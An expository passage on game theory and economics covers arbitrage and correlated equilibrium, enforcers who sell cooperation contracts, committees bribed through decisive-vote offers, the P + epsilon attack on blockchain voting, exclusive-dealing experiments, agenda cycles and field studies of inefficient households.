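Suppose a mediator picks an outcome at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own part in it. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following this advice when the others follow theirs. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator picks each player's part independently, so players learn nothing about the others' advice from their own.

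Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, gives an example in which two players want to avoid the diagonal:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator rolls a die to choose among the six outcomes off the diagonal. If he tells the row player to choose Bottom, she knows he has told the column player Left or Centre with equal probability. Bottom then gives her 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for Top and 0.5 for Middle, so she follows the advice. Both players average 1.5. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each option a third of the time and averages 1.

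Nau and McCardle's main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. All nine outcomes in this game are jointly coherent, because each has probability 1/9 in the Nash equilibrium. These include the three diagonal outcomes, where both players get nothing and could both have done better. So the observer may be unable to exploit a Pareto-dominated outcome even when neither player was tempted to take advantage of the other.

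To prove the theorem, let *g*ᵦ(*s*) be what bet *b* pays the player who accepts it if the outcome is *s*, counting it as zero if that player did not choose the strategy that triggers the bet. The observer picks a stake *α*ᵦ ≥ 0 for each bet. She achieves arbitrage against an outcome *d* if

$$\sum_b \alpha_b\, g_b(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } s, \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_b \alpha_b\, g_b(d) < 0.$$

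A probability distribution *π* over outcomes is a correlated equilibrium if

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\, g_b(s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every bet } b,$$

because this means that no player who receives a piece of advice expects to do better by choosing something else.

Suppose some correlated equilibrium *π* gives *d* positive probability and the observer also has an arbitrage against *d*. Averaged over *π*, the players' total winnings cannot be negative, because no single bet loses them money on average. But they must be negative, because the players never win money overall and they lose some at *d*. So the two cannot exist together. Farkas's lemma, a result about linear inequalities, shows that one of the two must always exist. If none of the combinations of bets open to the observer is an arbitrage against *d*, a flat surface separates them from the combinations that would be arbitrages. The direction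 perpendicular to this surface gives the probabilities of such an equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first prisoner's bet on cooperating requires −2 times the probability of mutual cooperation, minus the probability that only he cooperates, to be at least zero. Both probabilities must therefore be zero. The second prisoner's bet rules out her cooperating alone, leaving only mutual defection.

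### Would a cooperator take the bet?

The observer collects 4 only if both cooperators have accepted a bet that each is sure to lose if the other also cooperates. Nau and McCardle infer from a prisoner's choice that he prefers the payoffs of cooperating. But a prisoner who cared only about the payoffs in the table would have defected, so unless he cooperated by mistake, he must care about something else, and the bets he accepts should reflect it.

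Suppose the prisoners have signed a binding agreement with a penalty of 3 for defecting. Defecting now brings 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of 1 against a defector. A prisoner who cooperates will therefore accept a bet that pays him 1 or 2, which the observer would not want to hold. With the penalty included, mutual cooperation is the only jointly coherent outcome. If the observer kept offering the old bet, both prisoners would turn it down.

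Repeated play has a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits John Nash with observing that we can treat indefinite repetition as a fixed chance of ending after each round. Suppose the chance of another round is always 90 percent, and each prisoner cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating at 3 a round is worth 30 on average, while defecting now is worth 5 plus an average of nine rounds at 1, or 14. Cooperating today therefore shows that a prisoner prefers 30 to 14, not that he prefers 3 to 5.

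If he still took the one-round bet every time, he would keep only 1 per round, or 10 in total. He would then earn more by defecting, so the bets would end the cooperation that was supposed to explain why he took them. If he bet less than four-fifths of the full stake, he would keep cooperating, but he would be paying the observer and getting nothing in return.

Joint coherence is therefore a sensible test only if the payoffs include everything the players care about. For prisoners who care only about the numbers in the table, the test implies that they will defect and the observer will earn nothing.

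Nau concedes that the theory is "very stylized" and that players do not have to accept the bets. He sees the bets as a way for players to make their payoffs common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, respond to the objection that the betting market usually doesn't exist by arguing that if players cannot imagine such a market, it is doubtful that they know each other's payoffs as precisely as game theorists normally assume. This is a reasonable defence of joint coherence as a definition of rational play. It gives much less reason to expect that an outsider will make money, because that requires someone to take the bets.

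### Players with private information

*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau 1992) extends the theory to players with private information. The players now accept bets on each other's types, at odds that match their beliefs. They still accept bets that swap payoffs, but each of these now applies only if the player has a particular type and makes a particular choice. If the players can also communicate through a mediator, avoiding arbitrage leads to a communication equilibrium, in which players report their types to the mediator, the mediator advises each of them what to do, and nobody gains by lying or by ignoring the advice.

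For example, suppose the mediator in the firm with the idle machine arranges every beneficial sale, at the same prices as before, and the managers publicly commit to honest reports. A weak workshop manager then gets $50 if the laboratory's manager is weak and $20 if she is strong. If he had claimed $80 instead, he would have got $80 if she was weak and nothing if she was strong. By committing to honesty, he therefore takes a bet that loses him $30 if she is weak and wins him $20 if she is strong.

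He also thinks she is equally likely to be weak or strong, so he will accept an even bet that pays him $25 if she is weak and costs him $25 if she is strong. Together, the two bets cost him $5 either way. As long as both managers keep their commitment, the observer never loses and collects $5 whenever the workshop's manager is weak.

Under the second-best procedure, the same manager commits himself to a bet by being honest. He loses $16.67 if the laboratory's manager is weak and gains $16.67 if she is strong. The bet is even, so the observer can cancel it but cannot profit from it.

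As with the prisoners, the efficient arrangement is the one that the observer can exploit. She profits from the weak manager's unused opportunity to gain by lying. The second-best procedure removes that opportunity by sometimes leaving the machine idle, and she earns nothing from the idle machine.

### An enforcer who sells a contract

Nau's later remarks seem to contradict the claim that mutual defection is safe from arbitrage. In his 2011 presentation, he described Pareto efficiency as "itself a form of no-arbitrage", because an inefficient allocation is a riskless profit opportunity if people know about it and it costs little to fix. *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau 2025) again calls Pareto optimality a type of no-arbitrage condition.

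The remark fits Nau and McCardle's model of an exchange economy, in which traders announce which trades they would accept. An arbitrageur looks for a combination of these trades that takes money out of the economy without adding to its total goods. The stranger who bought the idle machine from the workshop and resold it to the laboratory made a profit of this kind. Nau and McCardle expect a few arbitrageurs to be enough to bring the economy to a Pareto-optimal state, at least as far as the announced trades reveal people's preferences.

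An arbitrageur can move a machine from one division to another. Each prisoner wants the other's silence but cannot buy it through the observer's bets. Someone who could sell that silence could profit.

Suppose an enforcer offers the prisoners, for a fee of 1 each, a contract that binds both to cooperate if both sign. If either refuses, neither pays and they play the original game. With the contract, each prisoner gets 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 1. The enforcer earns an intermediary's profit of 2, which he could raise to almost 4 by charging each prisoner just under 2.

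| | What the prisoners do | Each prisoner ends with | Outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, bets at full stake | Defect | 1 | 0 |
| Observer, bets at full stake | Cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| Enforcer, fee of 1 each | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |

The theorem and Nau's remark are therefore about different outsiders. The observer bets on the prisoners' choices without changing the game, whereas the enforcer changes which choices they can make. The prisoners forgo a gain when they both defect, but collecting that gain requires a contract.

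Nau's 2006 presentation brings such contracts into the theory by having each player submit a sealed envelope containing a move in the original game and a decision whether to join the agreement. The agreed outcome takes effect only if everyone joins. Suppose both prisoners join and each names defection as his move if the agreement fails. Either would have got at most 1 instead of 3 by refusing to join, so the observer has no profitable bet against them, and mutual cooperation is now jointly coherent. The bets now also show that both prisoners prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because a player who joins accepts a bet that compares the two.

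However, Nau proves that every outcome that was jointly coherent in the original game remains so in the enlarged one. If neither prisoner expects the other to sign, neither gains by signing alone, and the observer still cannot profit from their failure to agree. The enforcer can change this by paying a cent to anyone who signs, whether or not the other prisoner does. If each prisoner would defect without a contract, signing is then better for each of them, whatever the other decides.

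Expecting an enforcer also does less harm than expecting the stranger who rescued the firm's failed sales, because the prisoners' payoffs are public and they have nothing to misreport in the hope of a better deal later. But they have to trust the enforcer. Once both have signed, he could secretly offer to release one of them for a further fee of up to 2, since defecting against a bound partner yields 5 instead of 3. Prisoners who foresee this will not sign, because the betrayed one would get nothing for cooperating and would already have paid the fee of 1.

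Nau's two conditions matter as well. If it cost the enforcer more than 4 to watch the prisoners and punish defectors, he could not make a profit. If he doesn't know what cooperation is worth to them, he may offer terms that one or both reject. Suppose each prisoner gains either 2 or 0.25 from mutual cooperation, with equal chance, and the enforcer can't tell which but must charge both the same fee. If he charges each of them 0.25, both always sign and he earns 0.5. If he charges just under 2, both sign only a quarter of the time, but he earns almost 1 on average. He will choose the higher fee, and three pairs in four will go on defecting.

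An observer can exploit some inefficiencies without controlling anyone's moves. In matching pennies, one player wins $1 from the other if their coins match and loses $1 if they don't. Nau points out that risk-averse players would rather not play and would want side bets that cancel their winnings and losses. An observer could offer both players these bets and charge each a cent. One player's loss always covers the other's gain, so the observer earns two cents without risk.

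Nau's *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* builds such side bets into the definition of an equilibrium and finds that risk-averse players' expected payoffs are then Pareto efficient. This can only mean that they share risk efficiently, because the bets don't help players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player still gets more money by defecting, whatever the other does and however risk-averse they are.

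### An observer who sells advice

Nau and McCardle's observer needs players who accept her bets. *In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026) considers an observer who sells recommendations instead. She knows the payoffs and how often each player chooses each action, but not which actions occur together. A regulator might be in this position if it had each firm's history of bids but no record of which bids were made in the same auction.

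When a player is about to take an action, the observer may recommend a different one and charge a fee that depends only on the original action. The players can compensate each other, so only their combined gain from switching has to cover the combined fees. Chambers and colleagues prove that the observer can expect a profit exactly when no correlated equilibrium produces the frequencies she has seen.

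In one of their examples (omitting an option that nobody should choose), both players get 9 if they choose Top and Left, 1 if they choose Bottom and Middle, and nothing otherwise. The row player chooses Top and Bottom equally often, but the column player chooses Middle three-quarters of the time. Middle must therefore meet Top at least a quarter of the time, when Left would have given both players 9 instead of nothing. The observer tells the column player to switch from Middle to Left and charges him 9 whenever he was going to choose Middle. The observer also pays the row player 10 whenever the row player chooses Bottom, which covers the cases when switching was a mistake. The observer's average profit is ¾ × 9 − ½ × 10 = 1.75, however the two players' choices are related.

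If the players choose independently, the observer can work out how often each pair of actions occurs and base her fees on the pair. She can then expect a profit exactly when the players are not in a Nash equilibrium.

This observer needs to know the payoffs and how often each player chooses each action, whereas Nau and McCardle's needs to know only which bets the players will accept. But like the bets, her scheme counts only what each player gains by switching alone, and ignores the effect on everyone else. She would therefore earn nothing from two prisoners who always defect. If they always cooperated, she could sell each of them the advice to defect for a fee of 2, since a prisoner who switches alone gets 5 instead of 3. (The theorem's conditions also require a rebate of 1 for anyone who was going to defect anyway, but here nobody claims it.)

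If both prisoners buy the advice and follow it, each pays 2 and gets 1, ending with −1 instead of the 3 they had before. The scheme works only if neither realizes that the other is buying too. Together the prisoners lose 8, but the observer gains only 4, and nobody receives the other 4.

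## A committee bought with separate offers

The observer who sold advice to two prisoners needed each to be unaware that the other was also buying it. Committee members can lose just as badly even when they all know exactly what an outsider has offered each of them.

Suppose three people decide by majority on a project that would cost each of them $10, so they would normally all vote against it. An outsider who wants the project promises each member $11 for a decisive yes vote and one cent for any other yes vote. A yes vote is decisive if exactly one other member votes yes, because the project would then fail without it.

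| Other members who vote yes | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$0.01 |
| One | $0 | −$10 + $11 = +$1 |
| Both | −$10 | −$10 + $0.01 = −$9.99 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so it is a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. All three members therefore vote yes, and the project would still pass if any one of them switched to no. The outsider pays three cents, and the members together lose $30.

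*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows how an outsider can manipulate a committee at no cost if she can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. A 2004 draft illustrates the scheme with a developer who wants to build on a green that three neighbours own. The scheme works for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. In a committee of nine that decides by simple majority, the outsider needs to approach only six members. The project then passes by six votes to three, so none of the six is decisive.

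Every member ends up worse off than before the outsider arrived, so the outcome is a loss whichever member's standards we use. If the "project" is just that each member pays the outsider $10, this is a money pump in the full sense. She collects $30, pays out three cents, and can make the same proposal again the next day.

The outsider creates the inefficiency, since the committee was wasting nothing before she came. Its members had the same preferences and no secrets from each other, and they would have rejected the project. She will push it through even if it is worth only $1 to her, destroying $29 of value. A single owner who bore the whole $30 loss would have demanded at least that much.

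### Why refusing does not protect a member

The proof that an uninformed outsider cannot profit from a buyer and a seller at their second-best relied on the condition that each of them does at least as well as before. A committee member has no such guarantee. If the other two vote yes, the third loses $10 without having agreed to it. The outsider has to pay both yes voters when there are exactly two, so only the third member bears an uncompensated loss, but when all three vote yes, each of them bears an uncompensated loss.

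The members can't protect themselves just by talking. If they promise each other to vote no, a member who breaks the promise gains a cent if the others keep it and a dollar if one of them breaks it too. The cent matters because if the outsider paid only for decisive votes, members who trusted each other could all vote no, and none of them would gain by switching.

The members also have to believe that she would pay. She would owe $22 if exactly two of them voted yes, which may be more than the project is worth to her. In the version of the paper first issued in 2000, Dal Bó assumes that members ignore promises totaling more than the outsider's gain. She can still get the project for almost nothing if it is worth more to her than the combined losses of at least one pair of members, which here means more than $20. An outsider with more at stake may therefore pay less, because the members believe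 her larger promises.

### The same trick in a vote about facts

Some proposed blockchain systems rely on votes to establish facts about the outside world. In one called SchellingCoin, everyone who votes with the majority receives a fixed reward, *P*. Voters who expect others to tell the truth therefore have an incentive to do the same.

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes how to overturn such a vote, crediting the idea to Andrew Miller. The attacker promises slightly more than *P* to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. If *P* is $1 and the attacker adds a cent, a voter faces these payoffs:

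| | Vote for the true answer | Vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the true answer | $1 | $1.01 |
| Most others vote for the false answer | $0 | $1 |

Voting for the false answer is the dominant strategy, so that answer wins and the attacker pays nothing. A blockchain contract could make the promise credible by committing the attacker to pay.

The voters in this example still receive $1 each. Unlike the committee members, they lose nothing in the vote itself, which instead harms whoever relies on the answer. Whether an outsider has exploited the voters or used them to exploit someone else depends on whom the decision harms.

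The voters could in principle profit from the offer at the attacker's expense. If 51 percent of them voted for the true answer and 49 percent for the false one, the majority would collect the reward and the minority would collect the bribe. But each voter would do better by voting for the false answer, so the arrangement would collapse. Buterin prefers a remedy from Paul Sztorc, in which voters put down deposits and those in the minority lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is. The attacker then has to promise more than the deposit, so the attack still works, but only for someone who can show that they have enough money.

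Buterin finds the same weakness in Bitcoin. The miners who maintain its records earn a reward only if the version they work on is accepted. At the time the reward was 25 bitcoins, so an attacker could promise 25.01 to anyone who worked on a fraudulent version that was rejected. Buterin acknowledges that Bitcoin had survived anyway, and suggests that enough altruism among participants might leave attackers unsure of success.

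### What protection costs

Under unanimity, the project needs all three votes, so each member's vote is decisive when the other two vote yes. The outsider's original offer would then cost her $33, and the members would lose $30 from the project, leaving each of them $1 better off. She could reduce her offer to just over $10 each, but no further. She will go ahead only if the project is worth more to her than her total payment, in which case she earns an intermediary's profit.

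Other decision rules protect the committee less than unanimity but more than an open majority vote. If the ballot is secret, the outsider can't tell who cast a decisive vote, so she has to tie her payments to the result. The cheapest way is to promise two members just over $10 each if the project passes. If one member decides alone, the outsider has to compensate only that member.

Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity by a secret vote before they vote on the project. This rules out buying the committee for pennies, because members who foresee the loss will switch. But if the switch needs all three votes, the outsider can arrange her offers so that one member gains by blocking it. The fewer votes it needs, the more members she has to compensate:

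| How the committee decides | Outsider pays just over | Members' combined loss after payment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, open ballot | $0 | $30 |
| One member alone | $10 | $20 |
| Majority, secret ballot | $20 | $10 |
| Majority, unless all three vote to switch to unanimity | $10 | $20 |
| Majority, unless two vote to switch | $20 | $10 |
| Majority, unless one votes to switch | $30 | $0 |
| Unanimity | $30 | $0 |

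Only the last two arrangements rule out a loss for the group, and both give every member a veto. Vetoes can make a group pass up gains that would help everyone, as in Alice and Bob's market. So giving every member a veto, the surest way to keep the committee from being money-pumped, also moves it away from having a single utility function.

Members may be harder to buy if they care about how they vote as well as the result. Suppose voting yes costs a member $2 in conscience or reputation, whether or not the project passes. The outsider must then pay just over $2 for each yes vote, or about $6 in total, and promise just over $12 for a decisive one. The members still lose $30 net of her payments. In general, if a yes vote costs a member *η* and the project costs each member *θ*, the outsider must pay at least the smaller of 3*η* and 2(*η* + *θ*).

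This affects whether ballots should be secret. Constituents can punish a representative for a bad vote only if they can see it. Dal Bó therefore favours secret ballots in general elections, where voters answer only to themselves, and open votes in legislatures whose constituents are vigilant and well informed. When representatives fear punishment enough, buying an open vote costs the outsider as much as buying a secret one, and open voting also lets constituents remove corrupt members.

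The members can do even better by signing a binding contract before the outsider arrives. Suppose they agree that anyone who votes no will receive $10 from each of the others. If they all vote no, the payments cancel. But a member who votes yes now gives up far more than before, so buying the committee now costs just over $60. Dal Bó suggests that political parties may help legislators enforce such deals.

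### What private information contributes

Dal Bó proves that the outsider needs to know only an upper limit on the members' losses from the project. If the losses are secret but never exceed $10, promising each member $11 for a decisive yes vote still makes voting yes a dominant strategy for all of them. The members don't need to know each other's losses either.

Private losses can even leave the committee vulnerable to simpler bribes. *Buying voters* (2024) analyses a three-member committee whose members receive the same payment for any yes vote. Suppose each member's loss is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $10. A member compares the payment with the loss multiplied by the chance of being decisive. If all members accept whenever their loss is below some cutoff *v*, this product at the cutoff is

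$$v \times 2\,\frac{v}{10}\left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right),$$

which never exceeds about $2.96. With a payment of $3, there is therefore no cutoff at which a member would be indifferent, and the only equilibrium in which all members use the same strategy is for everyone to vote yes. The outsider pays $9, while the members lose $15 on average. With a smaller payment, everyone voting yes is still an equilibrium, but there are two others in which members with large losses refuse.

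Members can still agree to refuse together when they don't know how much each of them would lose. Anyone who would lose from the project has a reason to sign a contract to vote no, whatever the size of the loss, and two signatures are enough to defeat the project. Agreement is harder if some members might privately gain from the project, because whoever proposes the contract then can't be sure whether a colleague who declines to sign supports the project or has taken the outsider's money.

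Private information causes a different problem for a committee that wants to accept good projects and refuse bad ones. Suppose each of three members would lose either $2 or $10, with equal probability, and the project is worth $25 to the outsider. The project is worth doing unless all three would lose $10, so it should go ahead seven times in eight.

Under unanimity, the outsider has to guess how much to offer. Her most profitable set of fixed offers is just over $10 to one member and just over $2 to each of the other two. The project then passes only when both of those two have small losses. Ignoring the odd cents, the average results are:

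| | Project goes ahead | Outsider gains | Members gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open majority vote, decisive-vote bribes | Always | $25.00 | −$18.00 | $7.00 |
| Unanimity, fixed offers | 1 time in 4 | $2.75 | $1.00 | $3.75 |

The exploited committee produces a larger total gain than the protected one, because bribery gets every good project approved along with the bad ones. The members would still choose unanimity, because without it the outsider takes more than the whole gain.

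A cleverer procedure could not capture the whole first-best gain, which averages $7.63. Under a rule that approved every worthwhile project, a member with a $10 loss would see the project go ahead three times in four. A member with a $2 loss could claim to lose $10, so that member would need a net gain of at least ¾ × $8 = $6 to report honestly. Each member has a small loss half the time, so keeping all three honest would cost $9 on average, which is more than the project gains. The veto therefore gives the committee the same problem that the buyer and seller had.

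### Contracts that hurt people who do not sign

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives a general model of such situations. One party offers contracts to several others, and each person's welfare depends on what everyone signs. The offering party keeps the total gain minus whatever the others could have had by refusing. She therefore profits from making refusal less attractive, even if this reduces the total. When her offers are public and separate, and signing hurts people who don't sign, people sign too many contracts.

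A corporate takeover can work this way. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 each, but would fall to $6 under a raider who intends to loot it. The raider offers $7. A shareholder who expects the others to sell will sell too, because $7 is better than $6. If everyone reasons like this, they all sell and lose $3 a share.

But Segal also finds that an outsider who can make each person's terms depend on everyone's answers will choose an efficient outcome. This seems to conflict with the bribed committee, where such an outsider pushes through a wasteful project. The difference is that Dal Bó's outsider cannot charge the members anything. Suppose she can, and offers each of them this contract:

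- If all three sign, she abandons the project and each member pays her $9.99.
- If exactly two sign, they vote the project through and she pays each of them $11.
- If only one signs, there is no project and she pays that member a cent.

If nobody signs, nothing happens. The payoffs from signing and refusing are the same as those from voting yes and no in the first table, so all three sign. The outsider collects $29.97 without building anything. If the project was worth only $1 to her, she makes much more this way than by carrying it out. The outcome is efficient because the money has only changed hands, but the members lose as much as before, so they are still exploited.

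Such schemes depend on each person's answer affecting the outcome. Segal shows that in a very large group, even a small chance of each answer going astray can leave individuals with almost no influence, making the outcome inefficient again.

Exclusive-dealing contracts, in which a customer promises not to buy from a seller's rivals, are a well-studied case. Chicago-school economists argued that a seller could not profit from using them just to keep a rival out. A monopoly price costs customers more than it earns the seller, so the seller could not afford to compensate them. In an example from *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), the seller must sign up 90 of 100 customers. Each would lose 14 from monopoly pricing, so compensating 90 of them would cost 1,260, but the monopoly would earn only 1,000.

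The argument is flawed because a customer needs compensation only if their own signature affects whether a rival comes. Suppose a rival needs at least 15 of the 100 customers to survive. A customer who expects 86 others to sign loses nothing by signing, because no rival will come either way. But a customer who expects everyone else to refuse should refuse too. Unlike the bribed committee members, the customers can protect themselves if they trust each other to refuse.

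Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected parts of this analysis and showed how unequal offers can overcome that trust. In a reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the corrections and stressed that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions.

A version with two buyers shows how a seller can "divide and conquer". If a rival enters the market, each buyer gets 500 points and the seller gets 50. If either buyer signs an exclusive contract, the rival stays out, and each buyer gets 165 and the seller 500, before any payments for signing. Keeping the rival out would gain the seller 450, less than the 670 needed to compensate both buyers. But she can pay 336 to one buyer, who will sign, and nothing to the other, who loses 335 without signing.

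The seller does even better by approaching the buyers one at a time. The first buyer knows that if he refuses, the seller will give the second one 336 points to sign. The first buyer will be left with 165 whether or not he signs, so he should agree to sign for a single point. The seller can then keep 499, and the buyers lose 669 between them.

### Exclusive contracts in the laboratory

Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, tested this game on 198 students at the University of Copenhagen. Each student kept the role of seller or buyer for 20 rounds and met different partners from round to round. There was no actual rival, but the payoffs assumed that one would enter if neither buyer signed. The averages below are in points, and the second column counts only rounds in which the seller kept the rival out:

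| How the seller made offers | Rival kept out | Seller paid for signatures | Seller's profit | Buyers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Different offers, at once | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

Without any contracts, the seller would have earned 50 points and the buyers 1,000 between them. The sellers therefore profited at the buyers' expense, gaining 164 points on average in the third row while the buyers lost 342. But they had to pay about 250 points for exclusion that should have cost at most one.

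The first buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less. Boone and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people turn down small shares of a sum of money. The first buyers also had a practical reason to refuse, because when one of them refused a public offer, the second buyer signed only 51 percent of the time. Refusing was therefore worth about 0.49 × 500 + 0.51 × 165 = 329 points on average. Accepting gave the buyer 165 points plus the offer, so an offer had to exceed 164 points to be worth accepting, and the average offer was 182.

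Paying off one buyer also worked less well than expected. When sellers made different offers at once, those who offered one buyer more than 335 points earned 119 on average, while those who offered less and hoped the buyers would fail to coordinate earned 183.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, found that communication between buyers made exclusion less likely if the seller had to offer both the same terms. When buyers could communicate, allowing the seller to offer different terms made exclusion more likely, and she more often tried to divide them. In the 2007 working paper, they also report that secret offers weakened the seller.

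This last result has a theoretical explanation. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, show that dividing the buyers fails if they can't see each other's offers and don't infer too much from an unexpected offer. If one buyer would sign for a cent, the seller would not need to make the large payment to the other. The first buyer can't check whether she has made it, so he has no reason to sign for so little.

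Secrecy between the members doesn't protect the committee in this way. A member who receives the decisive-vote offer should vote yes whatever the others have heard. Voting yes is better even if the others hold out, so hoping that they will, as the first buyers did, is no reason to refuse. But the experiments suggest that a cent may be too little. A member who resents being bought loses only a cent by voting no, so the outsider may have to pay enough to overcome that resentment, as she did for the members who valued a clear conscience at $2.

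### Leading a majority round in a circle

An outsider may not need bribes at all if she controls the agenda, meaning which proposals the committee votes on and in what order. Suppose each of the three members starts with $10 and votes for any proposal that would leave them with more than they have now. The outsider makes three proposals, each of which takes money from one member, gives a little to the other two and leaves the rest for her:

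| | First member has | Second member has | Third member has | Outsider has collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| After the first vote | $11 | $11 | $5 | $3 |
| After the second vote | $12 | $5 | $6 | $7 |
| After the third vote | $5 | $6 | $7 | $12 |

Two of the three members gain at each step, so every proposal passes, yet all three end up with less than they started with. A majority would vote to return to the starting point if the outsider allowed it. The committee's preferences therefore form a cycle, like those of the diner who kept changing pizzas, even though no member's own preferences do.

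The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that, under standard assumptions about members' preferences, majority voting can usually lead a committee from any policy to any other when the policies differ in at least two respects. This requires members to vote on each proposal without considering later votes. If they foresaw the third result, they would all reject the first proposal. Under unanimity they would not need foresight, because the third member would veto the first proposal to avoid losing $5.

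## Households that waste resources or buy inconsistently

The bribed committee is a thought experiment, but economists have studied thousands of real households, some of them for years. They found that some households waste part of what they could produce, although no outsider profits from the waste. They also found that some buy inconsistently, in ways an outsider could in theory profit from. A household can do this even if each purchase is efficient at the time.

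### Husbands' and wives' plots in Burkina Faso

In many farming households in Burkina Faso, husbands and wives run separate plots and largely control their own harvests. *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry, 1995) uses this arrangement to test whether households are efficient. Interviewers visited 150 households in six villages about every ten days for three farming seasons. They recorded the labour, manure and harvest on each plot, which gave usable data on 4,655 plots.

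The test relies on diminishing returns. Suppose a husband and wife each farm an identical plot of millet and have ten cartloads of manure between them, and the number of sacks a plot yields is the square root of the number of loads on it. If the husband uses nine loads and the wife uses one, they harvest 3 + 1 = 4 sacks. With five loads each, they would harvest about 2.24 sacks each, or 4.47 in total. If the wife then gave her husband one sack, each would have about 0.24 sacks more than under the nine-to-one split. So in an efficient household, similar plots with the same crop should have similar yields, whoever controls them.

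Udry compared plots on which members of the same household grew the same crop in the same year, allowing for differences in size, soil, slope and location. Women's plots yielded less than men's, by about 30 percent of the average yield, or 20 percent under another estimation method. Men and children did much less work on the women's plots, and nearly all the manure went to the men's. Yet Udry found no significant difference in how productively men and women used the same inputs. He calculated that households could have grown 5.89 percent more of the crops that both sexes planted by moving labour and manure they already used between plots.

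Udry could not rule out that the women's land was worse in ways the survey missed, but it was no worse in the ways he could measure. The gap also remained on plots within 100 metres of the house, so walking time does not explain it. Household heads also had higher yields than the other men in their households, so the problem is not confined to husbands and wives.

*Gender Differentials in Farm Productivity*, which Udry co-wrote with Alderman, Hoddinott and others, puts the possible gain at 10 to 20 percent. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) repeated Udry's test and again rejected efficiency, but in households without extended family, yields on individual plots were close to those on collective ones. Using a nationally representative survey, Richard Akresh found evidence of efficiency elsewhere in the region, and Udry found no significant gap in the Sahel, the poorest part of Burkina Faso. Some households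 therefore do seem to waste resources, but far from all of them.

### Why nobody collects the loss

Udry suggests two obstacles to a deal between husband and wife. If she lends him land year after year, she may lose her claim to it, and he has no other asset to give her that would bring in the same income without more labour. He could work on her plot for pay, but she would find it hard to check how well he worked. In the studies Udry cites, couples quarrel over how much the wife has contributed to the husband's farming, and no wife pays her husband for work on her plot.

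The first obstacle is weak commitment, because the husband cannot bind himself and his relatives to return the land. The second is private information about effort. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to it directly, because the theorem concerns private information about types. Udry offers both obstacles as hypotheses and can't tell them apart with his data. The case of manure suggests that commitment matters more, since a wife can easily see whether a cartload has arrived, but her husband has to trust her to pay if she can do so only after the harvest.

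In the example, a trader could buy four loads from the husband for 0.8 sacks and sell them to the wife for 1.2, making a profit of 0.4 sacks. Both spouses would also gain, because the husband's harvest would fall by only 0.76 sacks and the wife's would rise by 1.24. But the trader too would have to wait for the wife's harvest and trust her to pay. A neighbour who borrowed her land would threaten her claim to it, and hired workers are hard to supervise. Udry found almost no hired labour or rented land in these villages.

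Udry calculated that moving labour and manure between households that grew the same crop would raise a village's output by 13 percent, more than twice the gain available within households. He suggests that spouses help on each other's plots because they share some goods or care about each other, and that neighbours have less reason to help one another. The loss within the household therefore remains output that no one produces, and the neighbours, who are the closest outsiders, are worse placed than the couple to recover it.

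### Spouses who hide money

Experiments can vary what spouses know about each other's money. Ashraf (2009), in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, gave each member of 146 married couples in the Philippines about a day's wage. They could save it in a bank account or take it as cash or gift certificates. The certificates were hard to undo later, because they had a time limit and only the named person could use them. Ashraf assigned couples at random to one of three conditions, and the husbands' choices differed sharply:

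| What the couple knew | What husbands tended to do |
|---|---|
| Neither saw the other's money or choices | Save it in their own account |
| Each knew what the other had received, but they could not talk before choosing | Commit it to spending on themselves |
| They talked first and saw each other's choices | Save it in their wife's account |

The effects were strongest among men whose wives controlled the household's savings. Women whose husbands controlled the savings behaved the same way, so who controls the savings seems to matter more than the spouse's sex.

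A husband in the second condition may waste money by buying something when he would rather save, because his wife can claim savings more easily than she can undo a purchase. Filipinos have a word, *kupit*, for secretly keeping back part of one's pay. Ashraf thinks couples agree on how to manage money when they marry but cannot fully enforce the agreement. Private information matters here because commitment is weak, and spouses can enforce the agreement more easily when they see each other's income and talk about it.

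Private information seems to matter more than commitment among Dutch couples. In *Private Information in the Family*, Bellue, Doepke and Tertilt (2026) surveyed both partners in 931 couples. In 40 percent of couples, at least one partner was not fully sure that each knew the other's income. If neither partner could hide income, an efficient couple would insure each other, so a good year for one partner would not change how they divided their spending. If one partner can hide income, the couple has to let that partner keep more in good years as a reward for not hiding it.

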